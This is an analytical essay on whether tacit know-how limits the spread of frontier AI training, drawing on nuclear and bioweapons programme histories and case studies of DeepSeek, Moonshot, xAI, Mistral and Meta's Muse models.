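Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with full access to the documents from Los Alamos, but its first two tests failed. The first left the tower holding the device still standing. Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so the failures don't prove that it couldn't have copied an existing weapon. The foreign programmes mostly had less help, but all seem to have succeeded on their first test. Their inexperience appears to have meant years of preparation rather than failed explosions.

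Generous funding may not have been enough to give Iraq's nuclear weapons programme the skill it needed. The programme began in the mid-1970s and bought advanced equipment and relevant computer programs from Western companies. When international inspectors examined it after the 1991 Gulf War, they found that it had produced at least five weapon designs, each better than the last, but none was final. One assessment blamed a lack of skilled personnel. The skill shortage was not Iraq's only problem, because it had also lost a reactor to an Israeli air raid in 1981 and had to turn to a more difficult way of producing fissile material.

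From these cases, MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if everybody stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the bomb would be uninvented in a qualified sense. A country could still build one, but would have to reinvent part of it. They say this might be easier than the first time, because people would know that it was possible, some of the skill would survive in civilian nuclear power and other industries, and a country might settle for something crude. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device assembled reasonably quickly by people willing to take short cuts.

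Later writers who accept the argument think the loss of skill mainly delays a programme. Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to respond. But a country with enough time and resources, a civilian nuclear industry and the will to succeed is hard to stop, as North Korea showed. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that the erosion of skills can make disarmament harder to reverse, but acknowledges that a disarmed state determined to do whatever it takes to rearm would probably manage it.

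Carrigan found that successful programmes almost always relied on their own citizens rather than foreign bomb designers. Many sent scientists abroad for training in the early years, often in civilian nuclear work. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. After the Cold War, the United States worried that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would move to hostile states, but there was no mass exodus. Meanwhile, Russia trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. There were exceptions, such as Iran's use of a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor, which Dennis describes. Still, a government that watched only for experts leaving would have missed most of the transfer of skills.

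### Evidence from small teams, and the role of management

The Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory began in spring 1964, seems to point the other way. It tested whether a few capable physicists with no background in nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose three young physicists with doctorates because they didn't know the subject. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, reports the project's conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

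The experiment shows that secrecy protected the basic design much less than officials might have hoped. The three participants produced only a design on paper, so it doesn't show that three people could build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi already accepted that students had drafted roughly feasible designs from public documents. The Soviet and British programmes had a working design from the start but still spent years learning to make it. In a comparable AI experiment, a few newcomers would write a plan for training a frontier model. They could probably write a respectable one from the many published reports, but it wouldn't show how they would cope when a training run went wrong.

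Work on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, is a harder test for the tacit-knowledge argument because the teams had to build something that worked. R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) reviewed the history of national centrifuge programmes and found that small teams had developed working machines with little foreign help. The Iranian engineers who lost centrifuges because they were assembled with bare hands had a great deal of information from abroad, so foreign help is evidently neither necessary to build a working centrifuge nor enough to prevent failures.

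Kemp's cases are compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's if the difference is how easily a team can try again after a mistake. Engineers can build one centrifuge, watch it break and build another, whereas bomb designers can rarely test the whole device. A small team can recreate tacit knowledge when it can make many attempts. This is an inference from the two sets of cases, not a result Kemp reports, and a prototype is still a long way from an enrichment plant with thousands of machines. But if it is right, the number of experienced people a team can hire matters less than how many times it can fail and try again.

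Bad management may also have slowed some programmes. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans points out that nuclear weapons projects launched since about 1970 have tended to take much longer than earlier ones, although the technology has become easier to get. He blames political leaders who interfere with their scientists' work, especially in states with weak institutions. Iraq is one of his main examples. He argues that it had many competent scientists, but its rulers ran the project in a way that prevented them from working well.

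The dates in MacKenzie and Spinardi's article fit his argument reasonably well. India's programme took about ten years to reach its first test and South Africa's took eight years to produce a weapon, compared with four or five for the Soviet Union, Britain and France. If lack of skill had been the only obstacle, programmes should have become faster as information spread and companies began to sell equipment that the pioneers had had to build themselves. But later programmes were more secretive, and some were less urgent, so management isn't the only possible explanation for the slowdown.

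Dennis also partly credits management for the success of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme. The army gave the project to General Leslie Groves, who had run the construction of the Pentagon and knew how to organize a huge undertaking. Management skill is itself partly tacit, but the distinction between it and specialists' know-how matters to a government or company trying to catch up, because hiring more specialists won't help much if their superiors keep overruling them.

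### Biological weapons

A biological weapons programme needs much less industrial plant than a nuclear one, so a shortage of materials explains less of any failure. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) describes how the Soviet Union moved production of one weapon from an existing site to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The new plant had written procedures and staff with experience from older sites, but starting production still took years of further work. Both sites belonged to the same state, so a foreign programme working from the documents alone would presumably have had more trouble.

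The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s caused no known casualties. It later killed people with a chemical weapon in the Tokyo subway. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the biological failure to how the cult was organized. It worked in secret, separated its members from one another and put people in charge according to its leader's wishes, which made it harder for members to learn from mistakes and share what they knew. Here too, the effects of missing skill and bad management are difficult to separate, because bad management kept the cult from gaining the skill.

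In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel argues that security analysts are wrong to assume that anyone who has read the paper on a new biological technique could use it. The analysts consider the published method and the equipment but overlook the laboratory skills and working relationships that made the experiment possible.

The usual reply is that such barriers fall as skills spread and companies turn them into products. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, companies sold machines that did most of the job, and users only needed training on the machine. A skill that once seemed a reliable barrier can therefore become routine within a few years. But one routine step doesn't make a whole weapons programme routine, and neither the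 Soviet plant nor Aum failed merely because it lacked one technique. Researchers have begun to test whether AI advice can do for novices what the DNA-copying machines did.

### How far the comparison applies to AI training

Much of the difficulty in the nuclear programmes came from building a weapon from its design. One weapons expert said the documents had never been exact enough to guarantee replication, and materials varied from batch to batch. AI developers can skip most of this step because they can copy programs and open-weight models exactly. A cluster is harder to copy, but chips and networking equipment are much more standardised than the parts of an early bomb were.

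AI teams also find out much sooner than weapons designers did whether something works. They can run a small ablation in hours or days, which makes this part of the work more like building centrifuges than testing bombs. When a large run fails, they can study the failure and go back to a checkpoint. Weapons designers couldn't do that, because their tests destroyed the device and nearby instruments, and often gave only an overall result that several explanations would fit.

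A newcomer to AI can also read far more than a newcomer to nuclear weapons could. Developers such as DeepSeek publish much of their designs, whereas Soviet weapons designers needed a spy to get American ones. And AI researchers can resign and join a competitor. The few dozen experienced American weapons designers worked for two government laboratories, and taking their skills to a foreign programme would have been a serious crime. If AI developers depend on a similarly small group of people, a rival can try to hire some of them.

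Large training runs are more like nuclear tests, because even a rich developer can afford only a few. A team planning its first one has to decide how far to trust a forecast based on small models, much as weapons designers did with simulations. After the testing pause of 1958, the designers found that they had trusted their simulations too much. A laboratory that has done only small runs could make the same mistake and would have no senior staff to warn it. DeepSeek's developers couldn't fully explain their own fixes for unstable training, a situation the designers at Livermore would have recognised.

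The leading AI companies also keep many of the lessons from large training runs secret. Unless those lessons leak, a newcomer has to repeat the expensive experiments, so secrecy and the cost of compute together can delay it as much as a lack of tacit skill can.

The weapons cases are less informative about which input is the binding limit. Fissile material is roughly comparable to compute, because it was expensive and governments tried to control it. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe control over it as the most prominent barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons up to the time they were writing. Building the reactors that produced the first plutonium took as many as 45,000 workers, many times the technical staff of Los Alamos. Nearly every programme had to produce its own material while learning to design a bomb, so nobody knows how long the design would have taken if the material had already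 been available.

Pakistan's nuclear programme is the closest match to an AI organization with a cluster and a published recipe but no experienced staff. If the news reports are right, Pakistan received both the material for two bombs and a proven design, and still needed years. This is only one case, however, and AI developers have advantages, such as cheap experiments and perfect copies, most of which would have made Pakistan's task easier.

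Apart from the programmes that were stopped or abandoned, the nuclear cases mostly suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a programme without preventing its success. The Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and Pakistan all succeeded. Iraq's programme failed, but a war interrupted it. Aum's biological programme is better evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge can prevent success, although the cult was much smaller than a state and the police broke it up after the subway attack. A determined government or a large company is more like the states than like Aum, so the histories give little reason to expect that a lack of tacit knowledge alone would permanently prevent it from training frontier models.

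A delay has different consequences in AI because the frontier moves. The bomb Britain tested in 1952 worked even though the Americans had tested theirs seven years earlier. A laboratory that takes five years to learn to train today's best model will not be frontier-capable when it finishes, unless the leaders have slowed down or it has learned to catch up faster. A lasting lag can keep the number of frontier-capable teams small even if every team keeps improving.

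The same lag offers much less protection to an agreement not to publish models above some fixed level of danger. Newcomers keep learning while that level stays the same, so a laboratory five years behind the leaders will be able to train and release such a model five years after they could have.

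## Case studies of small and new teams that came close to the frontier

Some AI developers have caught up much faster than the weapons programmes did. DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI and Mistral all started in 2023, and within about two and a half years each had a model that came close to the best available on at least some tests. DeepSeek is the most informative case because it has published its designs, its training figures and the names of hundreds of people who worked on its models.

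### DeepSeek's staff

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek inside High-Flyer, his Chinese hedge fund, which used machine learning to trade. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that DeepSeek "did not come out of nowhere", because the fund gave it computing infrastructure and trained staff. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress that trading firms often run their own data centres and look for unorthodox ways to make them faster and more efficient. DeepSeek therefore probably began with people who could keep a large cluster running, which Meta's OPT team had struggled to do.

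In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's first five papers. They found profiles for 211 of the 223 credited authors in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. They recorded each person's publications, citations and past institutions, which let them follow moves between countries.

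Thirty-one people, called the Key Team, had worked on all five papers. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had listed only Chinese institutions. Another 49 had listed an American one, but 31 of those 49 had spent only a year there.

The Hoover Institution essay *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* repeated the exercise in June 2026, after DeepSeek had published two more papers. The seven papers had 356 authors, 31 of whom were on all seven. If both counts are right, these are the same 31 people who were on all of the first five. That doesn't prove they all stayed, because DeepSeek has sometimes credited people who had already left.

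In the second round, 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations, or 53.5%, had worked only at Chinese institutions. The true share may be higher, because the update had no affiliations for 85 authors. In the first round, authors with missing affiliations had published very little, so they were probably young, and young researchers have had less time to work abroad.

The Hoover data show little sign that many of DeepSeek's staff had worked at the American laboratories. Many should have if the skill needed to train a strong model passed only from person to person, starting from those laboratories. But OpenAlex only records where people were when they published. An engineer who spent two years running a company's cluster without publishing would appear only as a former student. Zegart and Johnston classed just 17 of the 499 institutions in the first study as private companies, so their data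 are much better evidence of where DeepSeek's staff studied than of where they learned to train models.

The author lists also include many people who did not train models. DeepSeek's report on V3, its main model of 2024, has 197 authors. DeepSeek credited 148 of them with only research and engineering, and most of the others labelled data or worked on business and compliance. In its report on R1, its reasoning model, DeepSeek named only 18 of 194 people as core contributors. Four of those 18 were also the only core contributors to an earlier coding model. The lists don't show how much DeepSeek depended on those four.

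Zegart and Johnston used citation counts to challenge the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced young researchers. The median member of the Key Team had 501 citations in early 2025, compared with 338 for the median author of OpenAI's report on o1. This comparison favors DeepSeek because it sets a selected core against OpenAI's whole list, and the median for all of DeepSeek's authors was only 249. The Key Team clearly had some academic experience, but citation counts are weak evidence of whether someone can find a bug in a cluster or judge a small experiment. The people best at this may publish little, especially at a company that keeps its methods secret.

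By 2026 the median citation count for all of DeepSeek's authors had risen to 681. Zegart and Johnston acknowledge that this is partly because other researchers quickly took up DeepSeek's 2025 papers. Every author of a paper normally gets credit for all its citations, so someone who labelled data for R1 gained as many from it as its lead researchers did. The later figures therefore can't show how skilled the team was before it succeeded. The update also puts the Key Team's earlier median at roughly 700, whereas the first analysis put it at 501, so the method had apparently changed.

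Some of the profiles may also belong to other people. The American affiliations in the first study include Pfizer, a cancer centre and Boston Children's Hospital, which are unlikely employers for language-model engineers. Many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in Latin letters, so an automatic catalogue can easily merge their records. The study also lists Liang as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although published profiles say he studied and worked in China. Such errors would make the staff look more international than they were, and might explain why the authors with American ties had the most citations. The finding that most of DeepSeek's authors trained in China would hold despite such errors, but the findings about a few eminent returnees might not.

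DeepSeek's total staff was also small. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application* that DeepSeek's core team numbered about 150 in early 2025, and that the company had passed 300 employees when it released V4 in 2026. In a report on DeepSeek's June 2026 recruitment drive, the Taiwanese news site UDN gave outside estimates of under 200 employees for DeepSeek in 2025, 2,000 for ByteDance's Doubao, 3,000 for Anthropic and more than 5,000 for OpenAI. Many employees of the larger companies sell products or serve customers, so these figures exaggerate how many people it takes to train a model. OpenAI listed only 265 authors for o1, not many more than DeepSeek listed for R1.

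DeepSeek has since grown quickly. In June 2026 it announced that it would at least double every department. It later advertised about 150 more jobs, all in engineering rather than research. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) described it as still expanding rapidly in late October. Many of the engineering jobs involve running services for customers, so the later headcount is a poor guide to how many people a newcomer would need.

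### DeepSeek's compute and the $6 million figure

The fund High-Flyer started buying chips well before it founded DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek's engineers later described a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs that High-Flyer built in 2021, a year before the United States restricted sales of that chip to China. Meta used about a tenth as many A100s to train OPT-175B. DeepSeek's rise was therefore slower than it looks when counted from 2023, because part of the preparation came earlier.

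The company's papers show how it worked up to a frontier-scale run. A common approximation for the number of operations in pre-training is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. Zegart and Johnston reproduce the summaries of the papers, which supply both numbers.

| Model | Published | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate operations | DeepSeek's own claim |
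|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | January 2024 | 67 billion | 2 trillion | $8 \times 10^{23}$ | Better than GPT-3.5 in open-ended tests |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ | Among the best open models |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | Comparable to leading closed models |

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model built on its V3, and claimed that R1 matched the December version of o1 on reasoning tasks. A year earlier it was comparing its models with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original 2022 ChatGPT. Both comparisons rely on DeepSeek's own tests, and developers choose tests that suit them, but DeepSeek had clearly moved much closer to the frontier in twelve months.

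V3 became famous for its low training cost. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for the full training, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek said this covered only the final run. Zegart and Johnston write that experts put the true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars. Both figures can be roughly right, since the higher one is closer to the cost of being able to attempt such a run.

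The final run depended on earlier ones. DeepSeek had tested V3's main design features in V2, and by the approximation above, the two earlier models in the table together took more than half as many operations to train as V3. That excludes small experiments, any failed runs and the work on data. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns $100,000–200,000 a year, so even at junior pay a team of 150 would cost $15–30 million annually, several times the advertised cost of the run. A newcomer with $6 million could perhaps rent enough chips to repeat the final run, but it would also need to know what DeepSeek had learned from its earlier work.

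DeepSeek's use of compute was still impressive, since training R1 took perhaps a tenth as many operations as training o1. To estimate o1's compute, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built it on its earlier model GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the additional training, so the real ratio could be quite different. DeepSeek also had the advantage of following OpenAI.

Teams can also follow the leaders by training on the output of their models. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that training on a leader's output can make up for having several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. If so, some of the skill in these models came from the leading labs, which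 could make it harder to obtain by not releasing their best models.

A shortage of chips still affects DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reports that the company's servers were unreachable for about five hours one day in October 2026, and that some experts blamed a lack of computing resources. A developer that can train a strong model with modest compute still needs chips to serve it to customers, whose payments fund the next model. It could avoid this cost if it only wanted to publish the parameters.

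### Moonshot, xAI and Mistral

Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin and two colleagues founded in Beijing in March 2023, is the case most like DeepSeek. Press reports have put its staff at a few hundred. It had no hedge fund behind it, but Alibaba invested around $800 million in early 2024, some of it reportedly as cloud computing credits. In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3's. Since K2 started from V3's published design, Moonshot needed less know-how of its own than DeepSeek had.

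Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. An analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarized by the Japanese technology site @IT, placed K3 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. K3 ranked tenth on the Vals Index, which tests more practical work by AI agents. Less than a week after K3's release, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models, so it is unclear how much of K3's progress Moonshot could have made alone.

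xAI had far more compute. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023 with eleven others, many of them experienced researchers from other laboratories. Its first model, Grok-1, came out that November and was well short of GPT-4. In 2024 the company built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs in Memphis, by its own account in 122 days. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of a similar type, about a fiftieth as many. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Artificial Analysis gave it the highest score of any model on its index at the time, 73, compared with 70 for OpenAI's o3. It had taken xAI about two years and four months to get from its founding to first place on a widely used index.

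xAI's rise doesn't separate compute from know-how, because the company had an enormous cluster and a team that had done this kind of work before. A clean test would need the cluster without the veterans. But a brand-new organisation evidently doesn't need many years to become effective if it can recruit experienced people and give them enough chips. Epoch AI also suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. If it is right, xAI made up for some missing know-how by using more compute, and a rich newcomer might be able to do the same.

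Three former employees of Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. The company published a small but strong open-weight model that September. In February 2024, when it still had only a few dozen employees, it released Mistral Large, which it claimed was second only to GPT-4 among models generally available through an API. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the model had cost less than €20 million to train. Mistral had therefore come close to the frontier in ten months, though GPT-4 had by then been available for nearly a year.

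Mistral did not stay that close. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) summarizes a report from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, which lists the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 among the strongest open models and puts Mistral Medium 3.5 further down. Mistral's founders were experienced from the start, so a lack of know-how probably doesn't explain its slide. A shortage of compute is a more likely explanation. But Mistral also put a lot of effort into smaller models that are cheap to run, so it may have slipped because it chose different aims.

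### How far behind open-weight models are

Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones also measure how close these teams are to the frontier. Most analysts measure the gap by how long ago a closed model first matched a new open model's score. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap at four months. Most later estimates range from three to seven months, depending on the test.

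*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports Mozilla's September estimate that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. The estimate uses data from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla also found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but its estimate of the current lag is close to Epoch AI's.

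Extrapolating such trends is risky. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would close on that date. He didn't believe the result, because when he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, so the gap was shorter than earlier estimates but had not closed.

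Raschka put Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Moonshot's model. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, so owning compute is evidently not enough to be first among the open models. But Amazon may have used only a small part of its compute for Ergo, and most of its data centres serve other customers.

How close a team seems to the frontier depends heavily on the test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects what people cared about when they made it. Open models look nearly level with the leaders on a test that the leaders have almost mastered, even when they are well behind on newer kinds of work. For example, DeepSeek's R1 had excellent scores, but Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used it for economically valuable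 work. By contrast, they consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

The lag between open and closed models is also longer in cybersecurity, one of the areas that most worry governments. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, another Epoch AI analysis, Barry finds that GLM-5.3, the best open model on cybersecurity tasks, matches the scores closed models reached six to seven months earlier. Anyone writing a rule to stop the release of models that are good at hacking would have to consider this lag as well as the general one.

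Users who want to run a model themselves face a larger gap. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scores about 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one GPU scores about 23 points below. These hardware requirements limit who can benefit from or misuse the strongest open models, but not who can train and release them.

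By the half-year standard, Moonshot and the maker of GLM-5.3 count as frontier-capable on most general measures, and DeepSeek probably does too, based on its own estimate for V4.

### How far these cases can be generalized

DeepSeek credited fewer than 150 people with research and engineering on V3, not counting other roles, and OpenAI credited fewer than 300 people in total on o1. Any large company or middle-sized government can employ a few hundred engineers, so headcount is a low barrier to training a frontier model. DeepSeek's example also weakens the case that a newcomer needs many veterans of the leading American laboratories. Most of its authors seem to have trained in China, and it improved by publishing, testing and scaling up successive models, much as the small centrifuge teams learned by building prototypes.

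Even a team that needs only a few experts can struggle to find them, as the scarcity of experienced nuclear weapons designers showed. DeepSeek hired from Peking University, Tsinghua and the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which train many strong engineers. Its experience is therefore a better guide to what another well-funded team in Beijing could do than to what such a team could do in a country with few such graduates.

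*Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, so DeepSeek isn't a lone exception, at least within China. That makes it less likely that an extraordinary founder or a lucky group of hires explains DeepSeek's success. But these developers read one another's papers and reuse one another's designs, so they are not independent tests of whether a team can work out the know-how alone.

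The larger problem is that these cases were chosen because they succeeded. If DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI and Mistral were four of only five teams that tried with similar people and money, know-how would hardly be a barrier, but if they were four of a hundred, it might be a very high one. Their histories would be the same either way. To find out which is true, one would have to list teams when they start and then follow all of them.

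Around 2024, the Chinese press named six start-ups the country's "AI tigers": Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. By early 2025, 01.AI had stopped trying to train the largest models, and Baichuan was turning towards medicine. Both had skilled founders and plenty of investors, and they seem to have left mainly because training frontier models had become too expensive to justify. Losing two of six within a couple of years is a substantial failure rate, and the rate for newcomers in general is probably higher, because the press only noticed companies that had already raised a lot of money. DeepSeek wasn't on the list, so observers at the time were not very good at predicting which teams would do well.

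The four successful teams also started at a favourable time, when a few times $10^{24}$ operations were enough to get near the frontier and the leading laboratories had only just begun to sell their best models. DeepSeek now needs far more money than it did then. In June 2026 it closed its first outside funding round, of 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), and investors told UDN that the money was mainly for hiring people and buying computing power. A team that started now with what DeepSeek had, a few hundred engineers and 10,000 ageing chips, would probably learn to train a respectable model, but it would have much more trouble getting within half a year of the leaders than DeepSeek had in 2025.

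## Case studies of well-funded laboratories that fell behind

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Less than three months later Meta, which owned many times as many chips, released Llama 4 to widespread disappointment. Meta then hired experienced people from its rivals and recovered. Its recovery is the closest thing to a real test of how much an organisation with plenty of compute gains from know-how, although Meta also bought a lot more compute at the same time, which makes the effect of the hiring harder to isolate.

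### Meta's decline and rebuilding

A shortage of chips probably didn't cause Meta's trouble. Meta had trained Llama 3 405B on eight times as many GPUs as DeepSeek used for V3. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in January 2024 that the company would own about 350,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of the year, although it also needed chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users. Meta also had experience building strong models. Two of its Llama 3 models were the best open ones available when they came out, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026).

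Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Japan Today's *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026) reports that Llama 4 lagged while rivals in China, France and the United States kept improving. Critics accused Meta of manipulating its test results, and Fortune (2026) quotes a former Meta executive who denied that the company had trained on the test questions. However, Meta had entered a specially tuned version of Maverick in a popular chatbot ranking, where the public version did much worse.

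Meta was also late to reasoning models. Neither Scout nor Maverick was one, although several laboratories had released their own within months of o1. Meta's first major reasoning model seems to have been Muse Spark, which came out more than fourteen months after DeepSeek's R1. Anyone at Meta could have read the R1 paper, and the company had enough chips to try the method, so a lack of published knowledge or compute doesn't explain the delay.

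Zuckerberg responded by replacing much of the leadership and spending heavily to hire experienced people. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Kan and colleagues think the investment was mainly a way to hire Wang and the best people from one of Scale's research groups. Meta also spent over $1 billion to buy out Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross's venture fund. By the end of June 2025 it had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers, mostly from OpenAI, including Trapit Bansal. It offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and occasionally more than $1 billion. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI laboratory for twelve years, left the company.

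Meta spent more than $15 billion on the Scale investment and the fund buyout, about twice what DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round. Not all of this paid for know-how, since Meta also got a stake in a data company.

The new unit released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company spent nine months rebuilding its training process, including model design, the training algorithm and the choice of data. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 points on its Intelligence Index, compared with 18 for Maverick and 13 for Scout. Only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher, and the firm judged that Meta had essentially closed the gap in a single release.

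The jump from 18 to 52 exaggerates Meta's improvement relative to its rivals, which had added reasoning to their models during the same period or earlier. Kan and colleagues point out that Muse Spark trailed two contemporary open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks, whereas the Llama 3 models had been the leading open-weight models. Muse Spark was also weaker at long practical tasks. On Artificial Analysis' test of realistic office work, it scored 1,427, compared with 1,676 for GPT-5.4.

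Meta then released a new version almost every month. Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, so scores from different months are hard to compare. Muse Spark 1.3, for example, scored 62 in September but now scores only 37. The gap to the best model in the same month is a better guide, although the value of a point also changes when the index does. The figures for July and September come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), those for August from OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, and those for October from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

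| Model | Month in 2026 | Score | Best model's score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October | 56 | 58 | 2 |

The September row uses the version that anyone could buy. A stronger version, available only to Meta's partners, scored 62. In October, Muse Wonder Full also scored three points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. "These are true frontier models," Wang told Bloomberg, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*.

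In July, Kan and colleagues did not expect Meta to match OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of the year even if things went well, so by this measure Meta beat an optimistic forecast. But they cared more about how useful the models were in practice. Some of their engineers tried Muse Spark 1.1 and noticed that it tended to ignore warnings instead of fixing the problem, and they had no plans to use it for their own work.

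### Which change made the difference at Meta

Meta replaced staff and leaders, bought data and built data centres in little more than a year, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed, though the order of events gives some clues.

Meta described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design", so it probably didn't catch up by being huge. The company also claimed that its new methods could match Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. It estimated this by extrapolating from small models, as it had for Llama 3, and comparing how many operations the old and new methods would need to reach the same level.

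Meta might have gained part of that tenfold saving without hiring anyone, since other developers had published better methods in the meantime. But it also claimed that Muse Spark was significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, presumably open-weight ones. If that is true, copying published work wouldn't explain the whole improvement. Both claims come from Meta, which had reason to make the new team look good. If the tenfold saving is real, Meta had been wasting most of its compute, and better know-how helped it as much as ten times the chips would have.

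Data is a less likely explanation for the first model, Muse Spark, which came out before Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to write reinforcement learning tasks full-time in late May 2026. By then, Meta had also started recording employees' screens to see how people really work. Kan and colleagues consider this one of Meta's most underrated advantages. For comparison, the data supplier Mercor logged 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers. Meta's models were improving at office work before the engineers could have contributed much. On a revised version of Artificial Analysis' office test, their rating rose from 1,144 for the first Muse Spark to 1,376 in early July. The new tasks may have helped with the later gains, to 1,615 in August and 1,709 in September.

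Outsiders can also buy some of this data. Kan and colleagues report that laboratories pay more than $5,000 for one good coding task, and that three suppliers each take in over $1 billion a year. A newcomer with money can therefore buy part of the experts' skill, as biologists did by buying DNA-copying machines.

Compute seems to have mattered more towards the end. Meta trained the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a cluster of 27 data centres on six campuses in Ohio. Kan and colleagues project that Meta will have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Much of it will run recommendations and advertising, but they estimate that the part available for training is still comparable to what those two companies have.

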